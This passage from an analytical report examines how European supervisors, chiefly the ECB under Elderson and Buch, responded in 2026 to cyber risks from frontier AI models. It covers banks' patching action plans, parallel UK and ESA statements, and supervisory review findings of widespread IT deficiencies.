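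Elderson had called for patching "right away," but Buch called for patching in order of risk. She was also more careful about AI tools, with good reason, because a bank that lets an AI model scan its code may be sending that code to an outside company, and a model that changes code on its own can introduce new faults. Her conditions could delay a bank that was ready to start, but the bank could limit the delay by trying the tool first on open-source components, which are already public.

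The deadline fell 171 days after the interview, but it applied to the plan. Buch expected banks to take "immediate and proactive measures" in the meantime, so the deadline was less lenient than it may look beside Elderson's urgency. Banks that finished planning before starting work would have been unprepared on 30 September, when the first reports of AI-aided break-ins came from South Korea.

Smaller banks may have lost the most between the speech and the letter. In Zurich, Elderson had said the letter would go to "all banks", but Buch addressed it only to significant institutions, which left out many of the banks with the least money and the fewest specialists. Those banks could read the published letter, but Buch did not ask them to submit a plan to the ECB.

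Elderson had also told banks to learn from others, and Buch's annex gave them 13 references to guidance from cyber agencies, industry groups and authorities inside and outside the EU. She ended by warning that future quantum computers may break some of today's encryption, which the ECB planned to address in a separate letter. She wrote that banks had to start preparing now, although the change might take longer.

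### Statements by other authorities

On 15 May, two days after Elderson's interview, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience. Buch cited it in July.

The British statement had broader institutional backing than Elderson's answer because it came jointly from the central bank, the financial conduct regulator and the finance ministry. Like the ECB, these authorities could build on existing rules. Since March 2025, British banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to their important services within tolerable limits they set themselves, even in severe but plausible scenarios. The rules start from the services customers need, so a bank must consider how long people can go without payments as well as how quickly it installs patches.

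The three European Supervisory Authorities issued their own statement in July. They are also responsible for insurers, investment firms and securities markets, which Buch's letter did not cover. They can raise a problem with a large cloud company directly, while the ECB mostly has to work through the banks that use it. The ECB has a supervisory team for each significant institution and can check whether that institution has done what it promised.

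These statements made it harder for an international bank to dismiss the ECB's concern as one supervisor's view. They could also create extra work, since a banking group active in Frankfurt and London might have to describe the same patching programme to several authorities in different formats, using some of the staff meant to carry it out. Buch's reference to the British statement may have helped a little, because it suggested that a bank could use the same work for both the ECB and the British authorities.

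### The review of the action plans

The ECB has not yet published its assessment of the plans. In its written overview for the finance ministers on 9 November, nine days after the deadline, it said it was assessing the plans to identify areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry. On 7 December Buch said the assessment was still under way, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

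Five weeks is not long to read plans from more than a hundred banks, particularly if supervisors check them against earlier inspections. But the delay matters more than it would for a review of lending policy, because AI models improved noticeably between July and December, and a bank that wrote its plan over the summer could not have accounted for the autumn's attacks. Such a bank should update its plan without waiting for the ECB's comments.

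The ECB could learn things from comparing the plans that no single bank knows. If thirty banks all intend to move backups to the same cloud provider, each plan may look sensible while the banks as a group become more exposed to a failure at that provider. If most banks say they cannot find enough testers, the ECB may have to accept slower patching for some systems or encourage banks to share staff and tools.

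The public will probably see only general conclusions, because a detailed list of what each bank has not yet fixed would help attackers. This secrecy is justified, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the plans led to repairs or mainly to documents.

The best evidence would be changes in what banks do. A bank might report how long it takes to patch its internet-facing systems, how many important patches are overdue, and how long it needs to restore payments from a clean backup. Supervisors could compare those figures with those from before July. A rise in security spending would be weaker evidence, because a bank can buy an expensive scanning tool and still lack the staff to fix the flaws the tool finds.

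### Deficiencies at 92% of banks

On 19 November the ECB (2026) published the results of its annual review of banks, the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. Supervisors use it to score each bank's risks and decide how much capital the bank needs beyond the legal minimum. The latest review covered 108 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026), a notice from Banca d'Italia, Italy's central bank.

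The Italian financial site finanza.com reported in *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026) that the banks' capital was solid, but that 92% of them (about 99 of the 108) had deficiencies in digital security, the management of outside suppliers or IT controls. This supports Elderson's point in May that strong finances are not enough.

The 92% figure is the share of banks with at least one deficiency in a broad group of subjects, so a bank with an incomplete supplier contract could count the same as one that cannot restore its backups. It does not measure how many banks attackers could break into. It also does not measure how many had broken the law, because a supervisor can ask for improvements at a bank that already meets its legal obligations.

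Supervisors also look for weaknesses, and they will nearly always find some in a large bank with thousands of programs. A figure close to 100% is therefore better evidence that IT problems are common than that they are dangerous.

More worryingly, nearly three-quarters of the banks in the review received poor supervisory scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. These scores are better evidence than a count of banks with any deficiency because they take account of how serious the problems are. But a poor score combines many judgements and does not show how a bank would fare against a particular attack.

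Neither figure can show whether Elderson's interview or Buch's letter worked, because banks had to submit their plans by 31 October, less than three weeks before the ECB published the review, and many of the repairs will take years. The ECB told banks to make adequate, continuous investments over several years, according to *Sicurezza informatica banche*. The postponed questionnaire, due in February 2027, will give supervisors an earlier sign of whether banks think their defences have improved.
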